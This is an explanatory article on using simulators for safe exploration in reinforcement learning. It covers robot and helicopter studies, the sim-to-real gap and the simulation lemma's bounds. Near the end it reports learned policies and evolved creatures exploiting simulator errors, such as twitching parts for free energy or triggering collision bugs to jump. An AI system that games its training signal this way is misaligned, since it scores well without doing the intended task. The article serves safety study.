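# Simulation as a substitute for real-world exploration, from robots to software agents

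## What is simulated exploration, and why was it proposed as a safety measure?

Simulated exploration means letting a machine-learning system learn by trial and error in a computer simulation instead of the real world. It is used in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. By 2016 roboticists commonly trained agents in simulation. That year, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed it as a safety measure too, reasoning that an agent could make its mistakes in a simulator instead of around people.

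### A helicopter that has to learn to fly

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes a small radio-controlled helicopter that illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The helicopter's state at any moment is its position, orientation, velocity and rate of turning. Ten times a second, a computer picks an action, which sets two controls for pitch and roll, one for the tail rotor, and one for the thrust of the main rotor. The reward falls as the helicopter strays from the intended flight path, and also when the controls change abruptly. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, nowadays usually a neural network, and training is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

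To find that policy, the agent must explore, which means sometimes taking actions with uncertain consequences to learn what they do. In a common method called epsilon-greedy, the agent ignores what it has learned and acts at random with some probability ε. The agents in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which learned seven video games, began with ε at 1, so they played entirely at random. Over the first million frames ε fell to 0.1, where it stayed for the remaining nine million. With those settings, the helicopter would still receive about one random command per second after ε reached 0.1, and it would not stay in the air for the eleven and a half days of continuous flight that ten million commands would take.

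Other methods explore by being optimistic about untried actions. The agent in *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts by assuming that every action in every state earns the maximum possible reward, and revises this assumption only based on what it observes. If such an agent controlled a helicopter and had never flown it into the ground at full power, it would therefore treat doing so as promising.

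Neither habit does any harm in a video game. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers do not care if an Atari agent dies millions of times while mastering a game, because the game can be restarted. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) traces the trouble outside games to ergodicity, an assumption on which most exploration algorithms rely for their guarantees. An environment is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other or, informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Flying a real helicopter violates this assumption, because no policy can get the helicopter back into the air after a crash. Human novices lift the helicopter barely off the ground, put it down again, and for a long while stay low enough to shut it off and still land safely. Standard exploration algorithms take no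 such precautions. Abbeel and colleagues expected them to crash the helicopter every time, so they had a human pilot fly it first. Sometimes the main risk is to people rather than the machine. *Safety Gym* (OpenAI, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that begins its training by flailing at random while people work nearby.

A theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) suggests that better exploration algorithms of the usual sort would not remove the problem. It covers agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour eventually in every environment that a computer program could describe. Such an agent has to keep trying everything forever. With probability 1, it is eventually either destroyed or left permanently unable to bring about its own destruction. The paper counts the second outcome as incapacity,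 since a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. It concerns the infinite long run and agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so it does not predict what will happen in a particular helicopter's first hour. But it does suggest that knowledge of danger has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own experiments in the real world. Cohen and colleagues proposed a mentor who explores on the agent's behalf, and a simulator is another possible source.

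### The proposal of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of AI systems. One of the five is safe exploration, illustrated by an office cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper's public announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), describes the problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

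Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers often relied on hard-coded protection. For example, when a learning helicopter comes too close to the ground, a fixed routine can take over and spin the propellers to gain height. This works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

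"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that the more exploration happens in simulation, "the less opportunity there is for catastrophe". Some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations, but it "might be possible to learn about danger in simulation" and then explore more conservatively in reality. The paper added that simulated training was already common enough for improvements to fit easily into existing work. It left open how to update a deployed policy safely when the simulated trajectories behind the update do not perfectly represent what the policy will do.

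Simulation was one of several suggestions. Risk-sensitive objectives replace average reward with a measure that gives more weight to rare disasters, such as worst-case performance. Expert demonstrations give the agent a decent starting policy, so it needs to explore less. Bounded exploration lets the agent explore freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable, as when a quadcopter is high above the ground. Under trusted policy oversight, the quadcopter may dive as long as a trusted policy could still pull it out in time. Human oversight asks a person to review questionable actions, but there may be too many, arriving too fast. Simulation overlaps with some of these methods. To tell whether the trusted policy could still recover from a dive, or whether the next action would leave the safe region, a system needs a model that predicts the consequences of actions, which is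 a kind of simulator.

### Simulator, fidelity and gap

A simulator here is a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state and what the agent's sensors would register. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) treat simulators as approximations of real dynamics and observations. They consider a perfect simulator computationally infeasible because friction, noise and sensor delays are too intricate. Helicopters also constantly encounter turbulent air, which is chaotic, so tiny differences in starting conditions grow into different flights.

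Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the features of reality that matter for the task. A simulator has no single level of fidelity, because fidelity depends on the conditions being simulated. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, illustrate this with a common approximation in physics, which replaces the sine of an angle with the angle itself, in radians. The error is 1 percent at 14 degrees and 57 percent at 90 degrees, so the approximation's fidelity can be stated only for a given range of angles. They also argue that people can compare a model only with the best available knowledge about reality, not with reality itself. Both points matter for safety because engineers have many measurements of helicopters flying normally but few from the last half-second before a crash. A simulator's fidelity is therefore hardest to check in the conditions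 an agent has to visit to learn about danger.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how the same policy performs in reality, by the same measure. Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the performance gap and define it, for a policy π, as

$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|,$$

where *J* is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. They reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments, whatever policy is running. The distinction is useful because a crude simulator can still yield a policy that works, provided the policy tolerates the differences.

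A policy can still be unsafe when its average reward in reality is close to its average in simulation. Suppose a policy earns 100 points on every simulated flight and never crashes. In reality, it earns 100 points on 999 flights out of 1,000 and loses 900 on the other, which ends in a crash that destroys the helicopter. Its real average is 99 points, only 1 percent below its simulated average.

### Three claims in one proposal

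People who recommend simulated exploration as a safety measure may be claiming that mistakes made in simulation do no harm, that skills learned there carry over to reality, or that caution learned there carries over. They tend to make all three claims together, but the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Mistakes in a simulator are harmless almost by construction. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei credited simulators with most of reinforcement learning's successes so far, because agents there can try things "without meaningful consequences". If an agent crashes, the simulator can be reset. But mistakes are harmless only if nothing the agent does inside the simulator has an effect outside it, a condition that is easy to forget when the agent is a simulated helicopter. A physics engine on an isolated computer easily meets this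 condition.

Only testing can show whether skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world, and the sim-to-real gap measures how well they do. Training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy relying on such behaviour can endanger the robot and anyone near it. Saunders and colleagues judged accurate simulation of humans infeasible for many tasks, because it is hard to predict how a person would change strategy in response to an AI system, and they thought tasks involving people were the most safety-critical. For similar reasons, Ray and colleagues expected RL to shift towards training directly in the real world. That shift had not happened in robotics by 2025. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once, and credit them with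 breakthroughs in walking, manipulation and agile flight. However, the people in robot simulators are still mostly simplified figures with preset movements and basic reactions.

The claim about caution is the most interesting part of the 2016 passage and the least certain, because a policy can keep its skill but lose its caution when it moves from simulation to the real world. For the helicopter, learning a particular safe rate of descent in the simulator matters less than learning to descend slowly while the real machine's response is still uncertain, since the simulated rate may be wrong for the real machine.

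Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, tried to build that disposition. Their agent first trains in many sandbox environments whose dynamics vary in ways it isn't told about. It learns a set of predictive models that express how uncertain it should be in a new environment. In the target environment, it predicts many possible outcomes for each plan and, in one version of the method, scores the plan only by the worse half of them. Another version subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted chance of catastrophe. The researchers tested the agent with a wider car, balls larger than those it had handled, a running robot with a different joint disabled, and balancing poles up to 2.5 units long after practice on poles between 0.4 and 0.8. In each setting, it earned more reward with fewer catastrophic failures than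 the methods they compared it with. But the target environments were also simulated, so the tests only showed caution transferring from one simulator to another. The version with the catastrophe penalty also needs someone to label catastrophic states during training, so the agent learns to avoid only the kinds of catastrophe its designers thought to label.

An agent can also lose caution it has learned. In one Pong experiment, Saunders and colleagues treated moving the agent's paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. A human first blocked every such move. Then they lifted the block and imposed a penalty larger than anything the agent could win in the game. The agent mostly stayed away from the bottom but never stopped making the mistake entirely. They attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, so the agent had to repeat the mistake from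 time to time to relearn how bad it was. When they froze the learning of a trained agent and removed the randomness from its choices, it stopped attempting the forbidden move. Pong is a toy case, but a helicopter that keeps learning through months of uneventful flying could forget what it learned in simulation about the danger of hitting the ground.

### The objection in "Absolutist AI"

In *Absolutist AI*, the philosopher Barrington (2023) calls sandbox training the most straightforward solution to safe exploration, but gives three reasons why a system trained this way can still do great harm after release. First, no simulation models every relevant feature of the world, so some policies that succeed in the sandbox will fail outside it, perhaps disastrously. Second, designers want a deployed system to keep learning, which means it keeps exploring and might try acts that it should not try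 even once. Third, designers have less control over the data the system learns from after release. Barrington's example is chatbots that picked up racism from their users, such as Microsoft's Tay.

Amodei and colleagues had already conceded the first two points, writing that simulators are imperfect and that some real exploration would remain. They proposed a more conservative policy outside the simulator, which directly addresses continued exploration. It only partly addresses the simulation gap, because an agent that learned caution in a flawed simulator will be careful about the wrong things wherever the simulator misrepresents danger. It does little about bad data, because a chatbot can learn abusive language from its users without ever taking an action that looked risky.

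Barrington's own remedy is to train systems with absolute constraints, which prohibit certain extremely harmful acts however valuable they seem. He argues that this would sacrifice little learning, since such acts are almost never the best available. The constraints avoid some of the problems with the hard-coded routines of 2016, because a ban on killing people need not list every way a helicopter could kill someone. Barrington acknowledges that they must still cover every act the designers would want to forbid. The system would also still depend on its simulator. Since almost any flight carries some risk to bystanders, Barrington has the agent estimate the expected harm of each act and disregard amounts small enough to round to zero. A helicopter that learned to estimate harm in a simulator where people always step out of the way would wrongly treat a significant risk to bystanders as zero.

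## How were simulators used to spare real machines before 2016?

Before 2016, roboticists used simulators mainly to save time and hardware. Some of the earliest careful tests of simulators came from evolutionary robotics. In this method, a computer generates a population of random neural networks to control a robot, scores each one on a task, then combines and mutates the better ones to form the next generation. Like RL, it works by trial and error and needs a great many trials. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) cites an experiment that took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving on a small real robot, and adds that machines break down under such continuous random battering.

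Many roboticists distrusted simulators, the obvious alternative to real machines. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a paper for a December 1991 conference, Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. He thought real-world dynamics were very hard to simulate, and he warned that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they seem to measure and often return something else entirely.

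### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) of the University of Sussex tested whether a careful simulator could avoid this problem. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure light. They wrote general equations for its sensors and wheels from elementary physics, then chose the constants that best fitted readings taken from the real robot in many situations, a procedure known as system identification. They also measured how much the real readings fluctuated.

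The researchers evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a desk lamp. They set the simulator's noise to zero, the measured level, or twice that level. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, and each run took up to about an hour on a workstation. They then copied the evolved networks onto the real Khepera robot and judged by eye, on a scale of 0 to 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. With noise at the measured level, the average score was 8.0 for obstacle avoidance and 7.8 for light seeking. The averages fell to 6.2 and 5.6 without noise, and to 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise.

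The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One controller from the noiseless simulator always turned through exactly 90 degrees, which let it circle the room forever and score well. The real Khepera's turns were never that exact, so it drifted off the circuit and hit things, because the network did not respond to obstacles on one side. A controller from the double-noise simulator failed for the opposite reason. When it faced the lamp squarely, the readings from its two light sensors were too low to drive the wheels, but random noise in the simulator kept raising them enough to move the robot forwards. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and occasionally backed into the wall behind it.

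Five runs per condition, scored by the people who built the simulator, are weak evidence for the exact ranking. But no controller in the project behaved completely differently on the real robot, so the failure that Brooks considered nearly certain did not occur on the Khepera. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that he had less tractable robots in mind, and acknowledged that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than most. They expected their approach to become impractical quite quickly as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways.

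A simulator can add the right amount of noise and still miss how the noise is correlated between sensors. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two real light sensors an inch apart, with separate circuit boards and batteries, and found that their fluctuations were 85 percent correlated when a bulb was two feet away and 5 percent correlated when it was one foot away. She then evolved controllers for a Khepera robot in simulators with and without a shared component in the noise. Both groups did much worse when she moved them to the real robot. After further evolution there, the group from the shared-noise simulator scored 0.795 out of 1 and the other group 0.763. This small advantage appeared when the total noise was 5 percent and nearly vanished at 10 percent.

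### Making the simulator unreliable on purpose

Jakobi instead concluded from the jittering light seeker that the simulator itself should change from one trial to the next. Doubling the noise had not made the controller robust, because the extra noise was there in every trial and the controller could depend on it.

In his method, the designer first chooses a "base set" of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, such as how the wheels respond to commands. The simulator models these approximately and varies them slightly between trials, so a successful controller has to tolerate modelling errors. The designer must also add other features to make the simulation run, and the simulator varies these so widely between trials that any controller relying on them will sometimes fail. Since each controller's score is an average over several trials, evolution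 favours controllers that ignore these added features.

According to Jakobi's "radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis", controllers that perform reliably in a simulator with enough random variation will work in reality, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is. A poorer simulator needs more variation, but with too much variation no reliable controller evolves. Domain randomization, a standard technique in robotics today, uses the same principle.

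Jakobi first tried the method on a Khepera robot that had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light shone from, and turn that way at a T-junction. His simulator represented the junction by rotating the robot 90 degrees at the end of one corridor and placing it in the middle of another. The only inaccuracy was the wall behind the robot, where a real maze would have an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in others. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and simulated more than 17 months of robot time in four hours. The evolved controller succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

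The second robot was a camera on an overhead frame, which moved it around an arena as if it had wheels. It had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square while lamps above the arena flashed at different rates. Jakobi's simulator modelled hardly anything about the lighting. It gave wall pixels values from 0 to 13 and shape pixels values of 14 or 15, and it changed how it generated values within those ranges from trial to trial. The real robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. Earlier controllers, which had evolved on the real robot under steady lighting, were about 80 percent reliable under that lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. The simulator could vary the lighting more than the laboratory did, but Jakobi had also switched to a different kind of network and a different evolutionary algorithm, so the simulator may not account for all of the improvement.

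In a third experiment, described in *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi evolved a walking controller for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. Simulating everything that could happen would have been extremely hard, because legs might collide, pull against each other or drag the robot along on its belly. Jakobi reasoned that a robot that walks properly never does any of this, so he made the simulator match reality only during successful walking. It subtracted points for instability and belly-dragging but did not simulate what followed. After 14 hours of computing, the controllers walked and avoided obstacles on the real robot. Its legs had no position sensors, so Jakobi could only report this result, not measure it. Controllers evolved with an early bug also worked, even though the bug applied the instability penalty more or less at random.

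This shortcut is a good way to obtain a skill but a poor way to learn about danger. An agent in the walking simulator could not have discovered what happens when two legs clash, because the program did not model it. The designer also has to know in advance which features matter. Jakobi warned that for many robots, the dynamics of successful behavior may not be obvious beforehand or clearly different from other dynamics. He also acknowledged that a minimal simulator stops evolution from exploiting useful features that nobody thought of, a concern Meeden shared. Unforeseen hazards are missing for the same reason.

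### Helicopters flown first in a model

A crash costs much more with a helicopter than with a Khepera robot. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues (2003) at Stanford and Berkeley used a 3.6-metre Yamaha R-50 and put the amount at risk at about $70,000. An earlier learned controller had flown the same helicopter in simulation but not in reality.

They began by having a human pilot fly for several minutes while a computer recorded the helicopter's state and the pilot's commands. They used 339 seconds of this recording to fit a model of the helicopter's dynamics and kept another 140 seconds to test it. The model predicts how the state will change over the next fiftieth of a second. It does so by linear regression, giving more weight to recorded moments that resemble the present one. If *x* is the present state and command, the predicted change in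 a quantity such as forward speed is

$$\hat{y} = \beta^\top x, \qquad \beta = (X^\top W X)^{-1} X^\top W y,$$

where each row of *X* is a recorded state and command, *y* lists the changes that followed, and *W* contains the weights. The simulator then adds random noise, whose size also comes from the data. Ng and colleagues built in some physics too. For example, a helicopter responds to its controls in the same way whether it faces north or east, so the model did not have to learn this from the recording.

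The formula fails when the matrix $X^\top W X$ has no inverse, which can happen when the pilot never flew in conditions close to *x*. When it failed, the simulator recorded a crash, ended the flight and subtracted 50,000 points. This penalty discouraged policies from entering conditions the data didn't cover, which built in some of the caution that agents were meant to learn in simulation under the 2016 proposal. Before trusting the model, the researchers checked that the real helicopter's state rarely left the range the model predicted.

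Ng and colleagues then trained the policy, a small neural network with connections chosen by hand. A search program adjusted the network's weights to improve its average score over 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each. The search found no reasonable controller when every evaluation used fresh random noise, because scores differed by luck. The researchers therefore drew the random numbers once and reused them for every policy.

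On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter in a stable hover, more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. After retraining in the simulator, it also flew three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition fairly accurately, including one that involved flying backwards around a triangle with pirouettes along the way. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* (2004) reports that the same sequence of recording, modelling and training also produced a controller that could hover upside down.

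For the 2006 aerobatics, Abbeel and colleagues turned the sequence into a loop. If a controller that worked in the simulator failed on the helicopter, they added the data from that flight, refitted the model and trained again. They never flew the helicopter just to explore, and tried to fly as well as possible on every test flight. Abbeel and Ng had earlier proved that such a loop reaches the human expert's level in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially. In practice, it took at most three rounds.

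The researchers built the model for flips and rolls from five minutes of flight data, during which the pilot moved each control back and forth at varying speeds. The pilot flew upright throughout because the sensors were less accurate upside down. This was enough because, once gravity is subtracted, the forces on a helicopter relative to its own body do not depend on which way up it is. The first flip controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator but oscillated in reality, so the researchers increased the penalty for abrupt control changes. The helicopter then performed the first autonomous low-speed flip and roll. It also flew "funnels", steeply tilted sideways circles, for twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots could match that for one or two circuits at most.

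The computer made its early mistakes in the simulator instead of on the real helicopter, but this was possible only because a skilled person had already explored how the real machine behaved. If nobody can fly a machine safely, there is no recording to start from. Later work on fitting simulators to real data also depended on measurements that someone had to collect first.

### A car that learned from drawn trees

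Robots that use cameras are harder to simulate, because the simulator also has to draw what the camera would see. In *High Speed Obstacle Avoidance using Monocular Vision and Reinforcement Learning*, Michels, Saxena and Ng (2005) studied this problem with a remote-controlled car that drove outdoors at about 5 metres per second. Its vision system divided each image into 16 vertical stripes, estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle in each, and picked the clearest direction.

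One version of the system learned from photographs with laser-measured distances and another from computer graphics, and both were tested on real photographs. The version trained on graphics chose a direction with an obstacle less than 5 metres away in 11.0 percent of images, against 2.69 percent for the version trained on photographs. The two made the same mistake only 1.01 percent of the time, and a vote between them reduced the rate to 2.04 percent. Training on both sets of images together brought no improvement.

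More realistic graphics did not always help. Systems trained on the four crudest sets of graphics steered hazardously in 30 to 38 percent of images, worse than the 23.8 percent expected from steering at random. Adding texture and more varied trees lowered the rate to 11.0 percent, but it rose to 15.6 percent with the most detailed set. Michels and colleagues attributed the rise to the system adapting too closely to artificial shadows and haze that looked little like real ones.

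The researchers trained the steering policy entirely in the simulator, with a penalty of 1,000 points for each crash. Training adjusted only six numbers, such as the distance at which to take evasive action. The researchers set two more by hand because the simulator modeled the contact between wheels and rough ground too poorly. After they rescaled its outputs for the real steering and throttle, the policy drove the car at four outdoor sites. It averaged 19 seconds before crashing at the site with sculptures, trees and rocks, and 40 to 80 seconds at the other three. Those times are respectable for a toy car about 40 cm long, but a full-sized car that crashed as often would be far too dangerous to test this way.

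## How far can a policy's behaviour change between simulator and reality?

If engineers know how large a simulator's errors are, they can calculate an upper limit on how much a policy's performance will change in the real world. This limit is high even when the errors are small, because they can add up over the many actions a policy takes. In practice, engineers seldom know how large the errors are, and training steers policies towards situations where the simulator is wrong.

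### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

The calculation uses a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, actions, rewards, a rule for choosing the starting state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after a given action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The value of a policy in a state is the expected total reward from there on, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

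Robots rarely know their exact state and rely on sensor readings, so a model of a robot also needs to include observations. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about software agents, sorts the differences between simulator and reality into observations, actions, transitions and rewards.

Observations differ when real sensors are worse than simulated ones. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) used a small wheeled robot whose simulated version always received its exact position. The real robot estimated its position from wheel and motion sensors and was off by about 40 cm, although it had to stop within 20 cm of its goal. Adding a laser scanner cut the error to about 7 cm.

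A policy acts differently when its commands do not take effect as the simulator assumes. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes policies for a heavy vehicle with hydraulic motors. Delays in the simulation most affected the policies that had not trained with them, while noise had little effect on any of the policies.

Transitions differ when the same action in the same state leads to a different next state in reality than in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of batteries, which simulators rarely model. A motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and changes with temperature and age, so a robot that accelerates hard may get less torque than it did in training.

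Rewards differ between simulation and reality when the simulated score leaves out something the designers care about. On some real runs, the heavy vehicle shook and its hydraulic motors made a pulsating sound, although all four policies had moved smoothly in simulation. The researchers had not anticipated this, so no reward function penalized it.

One fault can fall under several headings. A late command, for example, also changes the next state and may change the reward. For the calculation, it is simplest to count observation and action errors as transition errors, since a misread position or a late command affects the outcome by changing where the robot goes next.

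### From small errors to a large gap

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It bounds how much the value of a fixed policy can differ between two MDPs with the same states and actions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof and an improved version.

The lemma uses two measures of error. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between the real and simulated reward for any state and action. The transition error ε_P is the largest L1 distance between the real and simulated next-state probabilities for any state and action. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. For example, if a robot slips 2 percent of the time in reality and 1.5 percent of the time in the simulator, the distance is 0.01, with 0.005 from slipping and 0.005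 from not slipping.

Let *V* be the policy's value in reality and *V̂* its value in the simulator. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s').$$

Subtracting the same equation for the simulator and rearranging gives three terms:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \big[R(s) - \hat R(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s) \big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big].$$

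The first term is at most ε_R. The last is at most γ*D*, where *D* is the largest value gap in any state. For the middle term, suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R_max, so that every value lies between 0 and R_max/(1−γ). The differences in probability add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from every value leaves the term unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint leaves values no further than R_max/(2(1−γ)) from zero, and the middle term is therefore at most γε_P R_max/(2(1−γ)). Together,

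$$D \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_P R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_P R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, perfect rewards and a transition error of 0.01, no policy can be worth more than 100 points, and the lemma allows a gap of 49.5. With perfect transitions and a reward error of 0.01, it allows a gap of only 1 point. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the difference by the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), here 100 steps. The allowed gap grows in proportion to the horizon for reward errors but to its square for transition errors, because a wrong transition affects every later reward.

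Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma exaggerates. Its proof in effect lets the simulator misplace another half percent of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. With a transition error of 0.03, the allowed gap is 148.5 points out of a possible 100. They instead tracked how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap after each step. With perfect rewards and R_max = 1, this gives

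$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)},$$

or 33.1 points in the first example. No smaller limit is possible. Imagine a machine that earns 1 point per step forever in the simulator, but in reality has a 0.5 percent chance at each step of breaking down for good. It is worth 100 points in the simulator and 66.9 in reality.

The overlap argument also covers catastrophes. Treat a crash as a state that a helicopter can enter but never leave. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, half the L1 distance, between the real and simulated next-state distributions. It is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step. After *T* steps, the overlap is at least (1−δ)^T, so the probability of having crashed can differ by up to

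$$1 - (1-\delta)^T.$$

With δ = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, the limit is 9.5 percent. The aerobatic helicopter receives ten commands a second, so 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. A simulator that is wrong by one part in ten thousand per step could show no crashes while the real helicopter crashed on almost one in ten flights of that length. For an hour-long flight, the limit is 97 percent.

### Errors that nobody has measured

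Calculating these limits requires knowing δ or ε_P. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) notes that "no simulator currently comes with an estimate of its accuracy", and measuring that accuracy takes a lot of data. If an event never occurs in 30,000 trials, its probability is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. For the helicopter, 30,000 steps would mean 50 minutes of flight, all spent repeating one action in one state. Since δ is the largest error anywhere, every other combination of state and action would need its own trials.

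Researchers can run fewer trials if they assume that the error changes gradually between neighbouring states. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) offers guarantees that cover the whole state space but hold only with a stated probability. They depend on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change. Such a limit is hard to defend where the physics changes abruptly, as when a foot hits the ground.

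Worst-case limits are also often much too pessimistic, because they allow for the largest error in every state, always in the harmful direction. L1 distance also ignores how far off a prediction is. If a robot's arm always stops at 10.0 cm and the simulator always predicts 10.1 cm, the two distributions do not overlap, so the transition error takes its maximum value of 2 and the limit is useless. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and averages it over the states that the policy visits in simulation. But its formula also depends on how steeply future safety costs change from state to state, and by the paper's own account, estimating either quantity takes data from the real system.

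A policy can sometimes work on a real robot despite large errors in its simulator. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a robotic fish in a simulator with no wake behind the tail and an almost ideal motor. They later measured the real motor's position gain, which sets how strongly it corrects its position, at about 5, compared with 800 in the simulator. In an outdoor pool, the fish still got within 5 cm of 11 of 22 targets, and 5 of 8 targets when the researchers disturbed it.

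The opposite problem can occur when reality includes states that the simulator lacks. The lemma assumes that the simulator and reality have the same states. Jakobi's walking simulator had no states for tangled legs, so comparing its states with reality would have missed the tangling.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found a similar omission in a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot. The available training data was a 200-second recording of simulated walking that contained no falls. Singh rebuilt the network, trained three versions on most of the recording, and trained a walking policy inside each. The networks predicted the rest of the recording accurately, but this did not test them on falls. Inside the networks where they were trained, the policies fell in at most 0.2 percent of episodes. In a separate physics simulator, they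 fell in all 80 test episodes.

More accurate predictions did not solve the problem. Singh also made 18 copies of the original developers' trained network and trained each a little more on data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted one and eight steps ahead better than the original, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk properly. Accuracy on recorded walking is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in the situations a policy meets in training. The policies from the three rebuilt networks had moved into states and commands about seven times further from the recorded data than the developers' own policy had. Singh used no real robot, so these results only show how policies fare when moved from one simulator to another.

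### Training finds the errors that pay

The simulation lemma holds for any fixed policy, but training selects the policy with the highest simulated score. That score may be high because the policy is good or because the simulation is inaccurate. Suppose that 1,000 policies are each worth 50 points in reality, and their simulated scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest simulated score will be about 66. With a million policies, it will be about 74, so a more thorough search makes the highest score more misleading.

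The simulator may overrate the policy that wins in simulation and underrate the one that is really best, so Lobel and Parr's limit doubles. With the same transition error of 0.01, the winner could fall short of the best policy by up to 66 points out of 100.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved solutions that exploited simulator errors. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks. His first simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, which moves each object in a straight line for a short time and then recalculates its velocity. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors accumulated when body parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, evolved for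 jumping, knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air.

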